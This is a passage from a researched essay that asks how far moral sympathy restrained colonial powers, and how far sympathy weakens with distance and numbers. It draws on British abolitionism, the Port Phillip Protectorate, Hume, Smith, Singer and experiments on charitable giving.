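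The main result in Australia was the Port Phillip Protectorate of 1838, in what is now Victoria. eMelbourne's *Port Phillip Protectorate* reports that Robinson, who had removed the Tasmanians, became chief protector on £500 a year, with four assistants on £250. They were supposed to travel with Aboriginal groups, learn their languages, set up schools and represent them in court. The district was about as large as Great Britain, and settlers were rapidly covering it with sheep. Courts generally refused to hear Aboriginal witnesses because they could not swear a Christian oath. The government closed the protectorate in 1849.

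Determined officials could sometimes punish murder. In June 1838 stockmen killed at least 28 Aboriginal people at Myall Creek in New South Wales. White employees reported the crime and testified. Governor George Gipps had the killers prosecuted, and seven were hanged that December, despite furious protests from settlers. Such convictions remained extremely rare, and later killers took more care to hide the evidence.

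The committee's admirers were not always willing to make sacrifices themselves. Edmonds and Laidlaw (2019) describe in *The curious colonial afterlife of the 1837 Select Committee Report on Aborigines* how the Quaker James Backhouse posted copies of the report to at least 26 influential people in Australia in August 1838. Some recipients helped found a society to protect Aboriginal people, but many, including Quakers and clergymen, went on to take a great deal of Aboriginal land. Edmonds and Laidlaw add that the reformers rarely opposed colonisation itself and hoped to make it humane. Humane colonisation was probably impossible where sheep and hunters needed the same grassland and water.

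McGregor (1997) explains that many white Australians also came to believe that God or nature had doomed the Aboriginal population. Like Burnett in California, they could regret the deaths without feeling obliged to stop them. In the 1850s Britain gave most of the Australian colonies self-government, which put Indigenous people under the control of the settlers the committee had distrusted.

### Need, fear, cost and nearness

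Colonial rulers' need for labour protected populations from deliberate removal, but it did not reliably keep individual workers alive. A master who had paid a high price for a slave lost money if the slave died, but a rubber agent in the Congo earned a bonus on that year's rubber and might go home before his district ran out of people. The colonists of Hispaniola needed labour desperately and still destroyed their workforce, partly because they could raid other islands for more workers. Indentured Indians had somewhat better protection, but it came from laws and inspectors, which planters often resisted.

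Rulers responded to fear differently depending on whether they could do without the people they feared. In Tasmania, Aboriginal attacks led rulers to remove the inhabitants, and in California a few killings by American Indians could lead to a massacre. The government of India could not remove 300 million people, so it gave way to them. In Peru, the emperor made concessions to the Spanish settlers because he feared them, as they were better armed than the people they exploited.

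When distant governments ordered restraint, the colonists who had to obey usually lost much more than the governments did. Charles V, Buxton's committee and the viceroy of India all proposed to help people in ways that would mainly hurt planters or settlers. The viceroy was the most successful, because the planters were scattered across small colonies and could not threaten him. In California, restraint would have saved public money, but the voters who wanted land outnumbered the Indians, who could not vote.

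Living near the victims seems to have made Lord Clarendon kinder during the Irish famine, but it did not have that effect on colonists. Settlers saw Indigenous people far more often than anyone in London did, and they also had the most to gain from taking their land or labour. The most effective witnesses had also been close to the suffering. Casement and the missionaries knew the victims but did not live off their work, and Las Casas began his campaign only after he gave up his encomienda.

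## Was the British campaign against slavery a case of moral sentiment overriding interest?

Buxton's committee could not stop British settlers from taking land, but he and his allies had already persuaded Parliament to end slavery in most of the empire. This is surprising because slavery was making Britain richer when the campaign began. Kaufmann and Pape report that British ships carried 52% of the enslaved Africans taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and that British colonies produced 55% of the world's sugar. The enslaved people lived thousands of miles away, and most British people had never met any of them.

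### Petitions, sugar and the ban of 1807

In May 1787 twelve men, nine of them Quakers, formed a committee in London to abolish the slave trade. They did not yet attack slavery itself, because they did not want to seem to threaten the planters' property. They also hoped that planters who could not buy new slaves would be less brutal to the people they already held. Thomas Clarkson travelled the country collecting evidence, and William Wilberforce led the campaign in Parliament.

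Supporters of the campaign sent Parliament 102 petitions in 1788 and 519 in 1791–92. The later petitions carried about 390,000 signatures, equal in number to nearly a fifth of adult men, most of whom could not vote. In 1789, 769 Sheffield cutlers asked for an end to the slave trade even though they expected to lose exports to Africa.

Campaigners also urged families to give up West Indian sugar. William Fox calculated in a 1791 pamphlet that a household using five pounds a week could prevent the enslavement or murder of one person by abstaining for 21 months. Clarkson later estimated that 300,000 people had joined the boycott. The sacrifice was small, but women and others without a vote could make it.

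The House of Commons voted in 1792 to end the slave trade gradually, but the Lords delayed the measure. Then Britain went to war with revolutionary France, and conservatives came to suspect every kind of reform. Mullen (2021), in *Henry Dundas*, adds that the cabinet was divided, the king was hostile, and the West Indian planters and merchants had a strong lobby. The trade also had defenders who owned no slaves. The historian Petley explains that many people valued it because merchant ships trained sailors the navy needed in wartime.

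These obstacles had weakened by 1806. Napoleon had restored slavery in the French colonies, so abolition no longer looked like a French idea. The naval victory at Trafalgar had made the British empire safer. William Pitt, who supported abolition but never made it government policy, died in January, and Lord Grenville formed a new government determined to pass abolition.

In May 1806 Parliament banned the slave trade to captured French colonies, supposedly to avoid strengthening colonies that Britain might have to give back. An opponent accused Grenville of hiding abolition behind the national interest. Grenville replied that if that were true, he would be glad "not of the disguise, but of the abolition". Here politicians were presenting principle as self-interest, the reverse of what they often do. Parliament banned the whole British trade early the next year.

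### Freedom, with compensation for the owners

The planters did not treat their slaves any better, and in 1823 the abolitionists began a new campaign to free them. By 1831 they had 1,300 local societies. The Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote to many middle-class Dissenters (Protestants outside the Church of England), who now made up about 21% of the electorate. In May 1833 campaigners presented 5,020 petitions with nearly 1.5 million signatures, almost twice the number of voters in Britain. That summer Parliament passed an act to end slavery in the West Indies, Mauritius and the Cape from August 1834.

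The 1833 act abolishing slavery gave slave owners £20 million and the enslaved people nothing. Most abolitionists opposed the payment because they denied that anyone could own a person, but Parliament was still full of wealthy men who did not want to weaken property rights. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) puts the sum at about 5% of GDP and defends the payment as the only practical and peaceful way to end slavery.

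More than 800,000 people were legally due to be freed, but most first had to work as "apprentices" for their former owners. They received no wages for most of the working week, so their labour helped compensate the owners for freeing them. Abolitionists complained that the country had paid £20 million and slavery was continuing. After more meetings and petitions, the apprentices became free in August 1838, and many planters turned to indentured workers from India.

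### The navy's campaign

Britain's ban on the slave trade did not apply to other countries, and in 1817 a British court ruled that the navy had no right to search foreign slave ships in peacetime. The government therefore spent decades negotiating treaties that allowed searches. It paid Spain and Portugal large sums, but slave traders could often escape by flying the flag of a country that had not agreed. Over about sixty years the navy captured some 1,600 ships carrying 150,000 people.

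The patrols alone did fairly little to reduce the trade. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* (2012) cites an estimate that they stopped only about 10% of it. Brazil outlawed the trade in 1831, with almost no effect. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships, and Brazil passed a new law, which it enforced. Naval force explains only part of this change, because by then Brazil also had a stronger government and leaders who were readier to act. Cuba, the last large market, banned slave imports in 1867.

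Many of the rescued captives did not gain their freedom. The historian Alan Lester writes that British officials forced at least 8,000 of them into the army and navy, and bound others to unpaid work for up to 14 years. Officials later sent some 15,000 from Sierra Leone to the West Indies, where planters were short of labour after emancipation. According to Blackburn, in *Gunboat Abolitionism*, captives handed to Spanish or Brazilian authorities fared little better than slaves.

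Some sailors seem to have felt real sympathy. In accounts cited in The Conversation's *Royal Navy sailors were appalled by conditions on slave ships*, they described a moral and religious duty to end the trade. But crews also earned money for each captive, and disease remained common on captured ships as they sailed to a British court. Britain spent a great deal to take captives off slave ships, then treated many of them as a supply of labour.

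### What did Britain give up?

Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the whole effort cost Britain about 1.8% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. They divide the cost as follows.

| Source of loss | Average yearly cost (% of national income) |
|---|---|
| Diplomacy, courts and naval patrols | 0.05 |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09 |
| Customs duties the Treasury no longer collected | 0.08 |
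| Business lost in trading slaves and supplying slave traders | 0.55 |
| Fewer goods sold to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Fewer goods sold to the British West Indies | 0.54 |
| Business lost in shipping sugar | 0.23 |
| Extra money British households paid for sugar | 0.24 |

These items add up to 1.95, but Kaufmann and Pape print a total of 1.78. The difference equals the figure for exports to West Africa, which they may have left out, perhaps because it overlaps with supplies to slave traders. They do not explain the discrepancy.

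About three-quarters of the cost, on either total, is business that Britain lost or never gained. Estimates of lost business are much less certain than a naval budget. If a merchant gave up slaving profits of £1,000 a year and then earned £700 in the cotton trade, he lost £300 a year, and so did the country. The table does not show whether the figures account for merchants moving into other trades.

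Lester objects to using the total as the cost of the naval squadron. The patrols, courts and diplomacy together cost 0.05% of national income a year, about one thirty-fifth of the published total. Over sixty years, this adds up to 3% of one year's national income. By comparison, the Treasury spent nearly 2% of a year's national income on the Irish famine before it decided to stop.

But accepting lost profits does count as restraint. Parliament gave up a growing business, and Britain's competitors took it over. British West Indian sugar production fell by nearly 25% in the 35 years after abolition, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled.

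Some of the loss was obvious to voters. Taxpayers could see the £20 million in the budget. Between 1835 and 1846, high duties on foreign sugar protected the freed colonies from competitors who used slaves and cost British consumers at least £5 million a year. In 1841 abolitionists helped bring down a government that tried to remove these duties.

They lost the same argument in 1846, when popular demand for free trade was at its strongest. Parliament began to equalise the duties, and Britain bought more slave-grown sugar from Cuba and Brazil. These purchases gave slave traders more business while Britain was paying for warships to catch them. By the end of the decade, slave exports from West Africa exceeded 78,000 people a year, close to their all-time peak.

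Kaufmann and Pape also estimate that about 5,000 British people died, mainly from disease, a figure that includes soldiers and officials in West Africa. A speaker in a History Reclaimed webinar put the navy's casualties at just over 2,000. Most sailors had little say in the policy, so their deaths are better evidence of what governments would accept than of what sailors were willing to sacrifice.

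### Was slavery already losing money?

The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain ended slavery when it no longer served British capitalists. He thought that the West Indian colonies were declining and that manufacturers wanted free trade instead of protection for planters. If he was right, abolition required little restraint from British elites.

Seymour Drescher answered him in *Econocide* (1977), whose title means the killing of a healthy economy. The evidence on 1807 strongly favours Drescher. West Indian sugar production set a record in 1805, and the British islands' share of Britain's overseas trade peaked at 21% in 1803–07. In a review quoted by The Victorian Web, Howard Temperley thinks Britain could have served its interests best by expanding the slave trade and producing more sugar than Cuba and Brazil.

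Williams's argument fits 1833 better, because the planters were weaker by then and sugar prices had fallen. But abolishing the slave trade had contributed to their decline by cutting off their supply of new slaves while their competitors kept buying. Kaufmann and Pape consider Williams's thesis discredited.

Other historians have looked for a less direct connection with capitalism. David Brion Davis suggested that industrialists found slavery offensive partly because attacking it made wage labour look fair. Stamatov (2014), in *Beyond and against capitalism*, objects that industrialists and merchants in France and Catalonia had similar economic interests but sided with slavery, so something other than those interests must explain why many of their British counterparts did not.

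Thomas Haskell proposed in 1985 that markets had changed how people thought about responsibility. We rarely blame ourselves for suffering we believe we cannot prevent. But a merchant who signs a contract in Bristol must keep a promise months later and consider how his decisions will affect a harvest in Jamaica. If he gets used to thinking about distant consequences, he may realise he could also prevent distant suffering, and feel guilty about doing nothing.

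Fox's sugar pamphlet illustrates this reasoning by connecting a family's weekly shopping with one person's enslavement. The slave traders are a difficulty for Haskell because they managed long voyages, complicated credit and distant partners, yet Stamatov finds that none of the traders joined the abolitionists. John Newton, a former slave-ship captain, did testify against the trade, but he had left it more than thirty years earlier and become a clergyman. People may have learned through markets to recognise distant effects, but those who profited from these effects had a strong reason to ignore them.

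Stamatov also points out that the reformers who pushed their fellow Quakers toward abolition were relatively detached from business. Many of the richest Quakers joined only under pressure. Haskell's theory may help explain why the campaign's arguments persuaded so many people, but it is less useful for explaining who started the campaign.

### From disapproval to action

Many British people disapproved of slavery long before they did anything about it. Few people defended it on principle, and in 1772 Lord Mansfield, the chief justice, ruled that a master could not force a slave to leave England. But the slave trade kept growing for decades afterwards.

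The historian Christopher Leslie Brown argues in *Making Sense of Moral Change* that disapproval alone rarely leads to action. He compares slavery with eating meat, which he thinks many people know to be cruel but accept as normal. In *Moral Capital*, he asks why a movement began in the late 1780s, although earlier generations had also known that slavery was wrong. He thinks the American Revolution created the right conditions. American patriots blamed British merchants for the slave trade, and the British mocked slaveholders who demanded liberty. Each side wanted to embarrass the other, and slavery became a political issue.

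Brown also argues that almost every abolitionist had some other purpose that mattered at least as much to him. His one possible exception is Anthony Benezet, a Quaker teacher in Philadelphia. Clarkson, who was in his twenties, hoped to make a name for himself. Refusing to own slaves became a test of what it meant to be a Quaker. Brown does not think these motives made anyone insincere, because people usually act when a cause connects with the rest of their lives.

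It is hard to say how much of the campaign came from sympathy. Ambition explains why Clarkson wanted to lead a movement, but he could have chosen a safer and more popular one. He became ill from overwork and spent much of his own money on the campaign. The abolitionists' sympathy had limits. Brown notes that they rarely asked enslaved people what they wanted, and that nearly all expected freed people to keep working on the plantations.

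### Sin and coalition politics

Kaufmann and Pape think religion explains why the abolitionists accepted such high costs. Many Dissenters and evangelical Anglicans believed that God punished whole nations for their sins. The loss of the American colonies in 1783 looked to them like such a punishment. James Stephen, a lawyer and leading abolitionist, asked in 1807 why England faced war and the danger of revolution, and told his readers to look "to Africa and to the West Indies for the sources of his wrath".

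Dissenters also had their own grievances against the people who defended slavery. The law barred them from many public offices and made them support a church they did not belong to. That church owned plantations in Barbados, and West Indian planters persecuted Dissenting missionaries. Attacking slavery was therefore a way to attack a corrupt and oppressive elite at home. For this reason, Kaufmann and Pape explain the campaign more by the desire for national reform than by concern for foreigners.

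They may separate the two motives too sharply. A Methodist who feared that God would punish England for slavery must already have believed that enslaving Africans was a serious wrong. John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, based his argument on natural justice. He wrote in 1774 that if sugar required slavery, it was "better that all those islands should remain uncultivated forever".

The abolitionists also kept checking whether their laws had worked. If they had only wanted to clear Britain's conscience, they might have stopped in 1807, when British ships left the trade, or in 1833, when Parliament formally ended slavery. Instead, they resumed campaigning each time they learned that the victims were still suffering. Kaufmann and Pape can answer that slavery on British soil was still a sin to be removed, but that answer works less well for slaves in Cuba and Brazil, who were outside British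 territory.

The abolitionists were never a majority in Parliament. Around 1800 Wilberforce could rely on only about thirty committed members in the Commons, whom opponents mocked as "the Saints". Kaufmann and Pape call the arrangement that brought them success a "saintly logroll". In an ordinary logroll, politicians trade votes on each other's favourite measures. The Saints would not compromise on slavery and disagreed about nearly everything else, so they had few votes to trade and could offer only the good reputation of their cause.

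In 1807 the governing class feared demands for a wider franchise and religious equality, and abolishing the slave trade let it respond to public opinion without losing power at home. After 1832 Dissenting voters could decide close elections, so governments of both parties found it safer to continue the naval campaign against the trade than to abandon it.

Lester takes these findings to mean that British policy was largely humanitarian out of self-interest. This fairly describes some ministers, but they gained from abolition only because so many people with no financial interest in it demanded it. The ministers' self-interest depended on other people's moral beliefs, as it does when voters punish a government for neglecting a famine.

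### The vote on the patrols

In 1850 William Hutt, a Liberal member of Parliament, proposed to end Britain's naval patrols against the slave trade. Exports of slaves had risen despite years of effort, and sailors were still dying. The future prime minister William Gladstone supported Hutt, but the Commons defeated the motion.

In *The long campaign*, Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan examined votes on ending the patrols. According to Marginal Revolution's summary, they found that ideology, meaning principled opposition to the slave trade, was the main factor explaining support for the patrols. They also found that at the campaign's peak, around 1850, the navy assigned more than 14% of its fleet to the patrols, which brought Britain no direct economic benefit.

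Votes are better evidence than speeches because they had consequences. But members may have voted to please their party or their constituents, and Lord John Russell's government pressured its supporters in 1850. Kaufmann and Pape add that by then many leaders thought giving up the campaign would damage Britain's prestige. The navy's commitment also had limits. The historian David Eltis, whom Lester quotes, found that the squadron shrank when the navy needed ships for the Opium War and the Crimean War.

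Russell's government had ended its grants to Ireland shortly before. British voters tolerated spending on Africans more easily than spending on the Irish, who lived much closer. The patrols cost far less each year, which probably explains much of the difference. Many British people also blamed the Irish for their own poverty, whereas slaves were plainly the victims of someone else.

### Revolts in Haiti and Jamaica

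The enslaved also fought for their own freedom. In August 1791 they rose in Saint-Domingue, the richest French sugar colony, and their war ended with Haiti's independence in 1804. Haiti abolished slavery three decades before Britain did. In 1793 Britain sent an army to conquer the colony and restore slavery, but it lost thousands of soldiers, mostly to disease, and withdrew in 1798.

At first the revolt frightened members of Parliament, who thought talk of abolition might cause a similar rising in Jamaica. But it also made importing more Africans look dangerous. Edward Long, a prominent Jamaican planter and defender of slavery, accepted that the slave trade might have to stop if the island's security required it. The war also ruined Britain's greatest competitor in sugar, which made the British colonies more valuable and abolition more expensive.

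At Christmas 1831 tens of thousands of enslaved people in Jamaica stopped work or joined a revolt. Samuel Sharpe, an enslaved Baptist deacon, had planned a strike for wages. Colonial forces killed hundreds of people, many by execution after the revolt ended. White colonists burned Baptist and Methodist chapels and put missionaries on trial.

The reprisals outraged Dissenters in Britain just before the election of 1832. Many of the victims were Baptists, and a shared religion made them easier for Dissenters to see as equals, though some Dissenters may have cared more about the chapels than about the people hanged. Buxton told the Commons that continued slavery would lead to civil war in the colonies. Fear of another revolt therefore contributed to emancipation, especially among members of Parliament who did not share his religious views.

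Fear explains only part of the decision to emancipate. The colonists had crushed the revolt within weeks, and Britain could have sent more troops, as it later did in Ireland. But it would have had to defend slavery at growing expense when the British public now hated the planters. The rebels helped create this choice, so British sympathy does not deserve all the credit for emancipation.

### How strong is the evidence for sympathy?

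The British case is unusual because the elite still needed enslaved labour in 1807. The Highland landlords and English ratepayers who helped people they no longer needed gave up some rent or tax money, while Britain gave up the profits from a system of forced labour that was still growing. Dependence on slaves' labour had made their treatment worse, and only something stronger than the planters' economic interest could end it.

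Fear partly explains when Parliament acted, since politicians in 1807 were more afraid of British reformers than of African slaves, and by 1833 they had reason to fear both. But it does not explain why hundreds of thousands of ordinary people signed the petitions of 1792. The slaves could not threaten these petitioners, and the government was more likely to suspect them of disloyalty than to reward them.

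The costs were large and fell partly on the campaign's supporters, who paid the taxes and bought the more expensive sugar. Slave owners received compensation, which made emancipation easier for them to accept, but they lost their political power. Still, most British people each paid only a little, and there was a limit to what they would pay. When the law changed in 1846, many of them chose cheap sugar, though households could have kept boycotting slave-grown sugar.

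Distance and race could be expected to weaken British sympathy for enslaved Africans, so campaigners worked hard to make people recognise a shared humanity. They printed a plan of the slave ship *Brookes* with hundreds of bodies packed into the hold, and Josiah Wedgwood's pottery made medallions of a chained man asking "Am I Not a Man and a Brother?" Clarkson thought the ship plan horrified everyone who saw it, but viewers could respond to either image without regarding Africans as equals, and few saw them that way.

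W. E. H. Lecky, a nineteenth-century historian, counted the campaign among "the three or four perfectly virtuous acts" in the history of nations. He was too generous, given the compensation, the apprenticeships and the treatment of rescued captives. But the campaign is good evidence that moral conviction, including sympathy, led a powerful country to act against its economic interest. It is weaker evidence that sympathy could have done this alone, because religion, party politics and revolt also pushed Britain to act.

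### How much depended on chance?

In 1792 people on all sides of British politics expected abolition soon. The war with France delayed it by fifteen years, during which British ships carried hundreds of thousands more Africans into slavery. The effect of public sympathy therefore depended heavily on events in Paris.

Brown thinks the movement might never have become political without the American Revolution, though some northern colonies might have acted on their own. He thinks Britain might still have had an antislavery movement if Clarkson had died of smallpox as a child, but a different one. He also believes slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century, because other countries abolished it only under British pressure or following Britain's example. Haiti is a clear exception, and France abolished slavery in 1794 before Napoleon restored it. But Brown is probably right that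 slavery would have lasted much longer in Brazil and Cuba if Britain had kept trading slaves.

Kaufmann and Pape know of only one clear case of international moral action on this scale, and they chose to study Britain because it was the most extreme case. We can't infer from the British campaign's success how often such movements fail. Many people may have felt just as strongly about other victims without finding a divided elite that needed their support.

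The last steps in 1807 were also precarious. George III forced out Grenville's government over a dispute about Catholic rights in March, the same month the abolition act became law. The next cabinet included opponents of abolition, as Pitt's had. Had the act failed, public pressure might still have won within a few years, but at the rate of the 1790s, British ships would have carried roughly 40,000 more people into slavery each year until then.

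## Why does sympathy weaken with distance and numbers?

In 1792 nearly 400,000 people in Britain signed petitions on behalf of Africans they would never meet. In October 1847 the queen's second appeal for Ireland raised less than a fifth as much from the British public as her first. Prejudice and politics explain part of the difference, but sympathy is uneven even without them. Most people feel more for one neighbour in trouble than for a million strangers, which matters a great deal to groups that have little besides sympathy to rely on.

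### Hume's sympathy and Smith's earthquake

Hume described how sympathy works in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). A woman who sees a man weeping infers that he is grieving, and if her idea of his grief is vivid enough, she begins to feel some grief herself. The idea is more vivid the more closely she connects him with herself, because he resembles her, stands near her or belongs to her family. People therefore sympathise more with acquaintances than with strangers, and more with their countrymen than with foreigners. Hume denied that people feel any "love of mankind, merely as such", but he thought that anyone's misery could move us if somebody brought it close and described it vividly. Abolitionists did roughly this with the plan of the slave ship *Brookes*.

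Hume also noticed that people judge more impartially than they feel. An Englishman approves of the same virtue in China as in England, although the English example affects him more. He thought we correct our moral judgements for distance, just as we allow for distance when we judge the size of a far-off house. Our feelings don't always change to match, so someone can sincerely think a distant famine is terrible without feeling much distress about it.

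His friend Adam Smith gave a famous example of this in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). Suppose an earthquake swallowed up China. A humane European would express sorrow, reflect on life's uncertainty, perhaps wonder about the effect on trade, and then return to his business or pleasures. He would lie awake all night if he expected to lose his little finger the next day, but he would snore soundly over "the ruin of a hundred millions of his brethren", provided he had never seen them.

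Smith then asked whether this man would sacrifice the hundred million to save his finger, and was sure that no ordinary person would. He concluded that conscience stops the man, because sympathy had already proved weaker than his worry about the finger. Smith pictured conscience as a judge inside us who reminds us that each of us is "but one of the multitude". He thought we obey it out of love for what is honourable and concern for the dignity of our own character.

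In Smith's example, conscience stops the man from killing strangers to save his finger, but nothing makes him send money to survivors. Smith thought a European could do nothing for people so far away, and that worrying about them was useless. The choice is also unusually clear, because the man knows that strangers will die if he saves his finger. A landlord who cleared a valley, or a minister who ended famine relief, could tell himself that the victims would be better off in the long run or that someone else was responsible for them. His conscience might have stopped him from openly trading lives for rent, but not from doing much the same thing in the name of improvement.

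### Singer's pond

By 1971 people in Europe could do something about disasters in Asia. Millions of refugees had fled from East Bengal to India, and the Australian philosopher Peter Singer wrote *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) in response. His argument has three premises:

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it.
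3. People in rich countries can prevent some of this suffering by giving money to relief organisations, and much of what they would give up is far less important.

It follows that they ought to give as a duty, not as an act of generosity. Singer supported the second premise with the example of a man who walks past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. He ought to wade in, even though it will muddy his clothes. The premise contains no exception for distance, so for Singer it makes no moral difference whether the child is ten yards away or in Bengal. He also compared the £14.75 million Britain had given to the refugees with the more than £275 million it had already spent on developing Concorde, a supersonic airliner.

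The main objection is that the second premise implies too much sacrifice. Suppose the man passes the pond every morning and there is always another child in it. Each rescue takes only an hour and dirties his clothes, so he must save every child, and continue until he has lost his job and another rescue would mean giving up something as important as a life. Few people believe that morality requires this. Singer offered a weaker version, in which we must give up only what has no moral significance, but even that would require far more than most people give.

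But this objection concerns how much a person must sacrifice in total. It would be just as strong if all the ponds were in the man's own village, so it does not show that distance matters. Some philosophers, notably Frances Kamm, argue that nearness itself can strengthen a duty to rescue. Their view is hard to test against our intuitions, because nearness usually comes with other advantages. The man at the pond can see the danger, knows that his help will work, and is the only person there. A donor to famine relief has to trust someone else's report on the danger and the remedy, and shares the duty with millions of others. These differences may justify part of our weaker response to distant people. They also change over time, as they did between Smith's day and Singer's.

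### Do people give more to a child with a name?

Hume's theory implies that people should give more help to a vividly described victim than to victims presented as a statistic. To test this, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, paid people at a university in Pennsylvania $5 each to answer a survey about technology. Participants received the money in one-dollar bills, with an envelope and a letter inviting them to give some of it to Save the Children. Some letters contained statistics, such as that food shortages were affecting more than three million children in Malawi. Others showed a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali, and described her poverty. Participants decided in private how much to give and sealed the envelope.

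In the first experiment, half of the 121 participants first read a short note explaining that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. Without the note, people gave an average of $2.83 after reading about Rokia and $1.17 after reading the statistics. With the note, they gave $1.36 and $1.26. The note removed most of the difference, but only by making people less generous to the girl.

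In another experiment, with 159 people, adding statistics to the letter about Rokia had a similar effect. The letter alone raised $2.38 a person, the statistics alone raised $1.14, and the two together raised $1.43. Small and colleagues concluded that calculation weakens sympathy for an individual without creating any for large numbers of people.

Later evidence gives this theory much less support. The first experiment had only about thirty people in each group, so a large difference could easily have arisen by chance. A 2016 meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley combined 41 results from 22 experiments and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. If that is right, identification accounts for about a quarter of one per cent of the variation in how much people help. Maier, Wong and Feldman then corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, and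 the average fell to 0.002.

Maier and colleagues also repeated the work of Small and colleagues as a registered report, in which a journal approves the plan before anyone knows the results. They found no support for the effect, according to FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* (Lake, 2026) describes a review by Rene Bekkers and colleagues, not yet peer-reviewed, that reached the same conclusion from field experiments.

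The link between feeling and giving seems to be weaker than the theory assumed. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll, 2024) reports five studies with nearly 8,000 participants. Photographs and personal stories made people feel more, but did not make them offer more money. In one study, a personal letter from parents even reduced the amount people said they would give to a children's cancer charity. These gifts were hypothetical, whereas Small and colleagues used real money. But even in their study, the people who gave more to Rokia did not report significantly stronger feelings than those who had read the statistics.

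Some individual victims do attract large sums. Americans sent more than $700,000 to "Baby Jessica", who fell into a well in Texas in 1987. But we remember her partly because her case was exceptional, and many other children with names and faces receive nothing. Bekkers and colleagues find better support for more practical influences. People give more when somebody asks them directly and when they expect the gift to achieve something.

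If so, the photographs of starving people in Calcutta in 1943 may have mattered more because they made the famine hard to deny than because they aroused pity. A government can answer a report of distress by insisting that there is enough food, but this is much harder when people have seen pictures of bodies in the street.

### Twenty children and one child

People rarely say they would give twenty times as much to help twenty children as to help one, as they might if each child mattered equally and they could afford it. Psychologists call this insensitivity to scale. In a survey from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked Americans what they would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answer was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000.

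People can be more generous to a group if they are first asked about one of its members. Moche and colleagues asked Americans to imagine that a kindergarten wanted Christmas presents for 20 children from poor families. Participants asked only about the whole group offered $47 on average. Others first said how much they would give to one child, and then offered an average of $90 for all 20. Bekkers and colleagues count the effect of this method, known as unit asking, among the findings that hold up. The effect suggests that many people believe additional children matter but don't think about them separately unless prompted.

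Proportions also affect how people value lives. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021) describe earlier experiments in which people preferred saving 4,500 lives out of 11,000 to saving 4,500 out of 250,000. The first rescue saves 41% of those in danger, and the second less than 2%. Small (2010) similarly describes the general finding that people value a single life much less when the population at risk is large. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* argues, however, that knowing about people we can't help should not discourage us from helping those we can.

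A more pessimistic claim is that concern falls as the number of victims grows. If so, someone who would give $5 to help one child might give only $3 to help eight, whereas someone who was merely insensitive to scale would give $5 in either case. In 2005, Kogut and Ritov reported that people offered more to help one sick child, identified by name and photograph, than to help a group of eight. But a later attempt to replicate one of their experiments, with more than 1,800 Americans, found no such difference. There is good evidence that sympathy does not rise in proportion to the number of victims, but much weaker evidence that it falls.

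Even if donors give the same total however many people need help, this does little in a large disaster, as the contrast between Ireland and the Highlands showed. If donors also care about the proportion of people they can save, those who gave to the Highlands may have been encouraged that they could save nearly everyone.

Laws are less prone to this weakness. An English overseer could pay twenty pensions without feeling more pity than he would for one person, and the Indian Famine Codes offered a wage to every labourer who came to the works. Both systems had other failings, but the amount of relief did not depend on anyone's sympathy growing with the number of people in need.

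### How far do people extend their concern?

Physical distance is hard to study on its own. Experiments that vary it have given mixed results, partly because donors may assume that people farther away are needier. Group membership has a clearer effect. *Factors impacting effective altruism*, which repeated earlier experiments on charity with about 1,400 Americans, found a moderate preference for helping people in one's own group. It also notes that donors generally favour people close to them.

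People differ a good deal in this preference. The economist Benjamin Enke and his colleagues measure "moral universalism", the extent to which someone treats strangers the same as members of their own groups. In a typical question, a person splits $100 between a fellow citizen and an equally rich stranger from elsewhere in the world. An even split shows complete universalism on that question, while giving the fellow citizen $80 shows strong loyalty to the group. In a representative American sample, rich people were less universalist than poorer ones. Older people, men, and rural and religious people also scored lower. Alexander Cappelen, Enke and Bertil Tungodden later asked about 64,000 people in 60 countries similar questions and found large differences between and within countries.

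The $100 has to go to someone, so a person who cares equally little about everybody gets the same high score as one who cares equally deeply, and the score therefore doesn't measure generosity. Enke and his colleagues also found that universalists gave more money to global causes but less to local ones. Loyalty to a group can therefore protect weak people who belong to it. A Highland tenant had more to gain from a chief who favoured his own clan than from one who treated him like any other Scot, at least while the chief still counted him as kin. An enslaved African in Jamaica, by contrast, depended on British people whose concern extended beyond their own nation.

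Other experiments have studied elites' preferences more directly. Raymond Fisman and colleagues (2015) compared students at Yale Law School, many of whom go on to powerful jobs, with a broad sample of Americans. Participants divided money between themselves and an anonymous person, and the cost of giving varied by round. Each dollar a participant gave up might bring the other person two dollars in one round and only fifty cents in another. Someone who cares about equality gives up more money when giving is expensive, because it takes more to bring the other person up to the same level, while someone who cares about efficiency gives up more when giving is cheap, because this increases the total.

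The Yale students put more weight on their own gains than the other Americans did, and much more weight on efficiency relative to equality. Alain Cohn and colleagues studied Americans in roughly the top 5% by income and wealth. Participants could redistribute money only between other people, so they could not gain personally. The wealthy participants accepted more inequality than the rest of the population.

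Both experiments involved small stakes and put nobody's life at risk, so neither shows that rich people would let anyone starve. But an elite that cares mainly about total output will more easily accept arguments like those for the Sutherland sheep farms or for larger farms in Ireland.

### The aid cuts of 2025 and 2026

Foreign aid is a present-day test of sympathy at a distance. Donor countries have little need for most recipients' labour, and recipients can't vote in the donors' elections. Self-interest still plays a part, because aid can win allies, discourage migration and contain epidemics. An official quoted in El País's *La ayuda al desarrollo registra el mayor desplome de su historia* (2026) points out that aid last fell for three years in a row in 1993–95, around the end of the Cold War. This suggests that rivalry with the Soviet Union had been one reason for giving.

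But rivalry doesn't explain everything. In 2003 the United States launched PEPFAR, a programme to treat and prevent HIV, mostly in Africa. Evangelical Christians were among its strongest supporters, and the State Department credits it with saving about 25 million lives.

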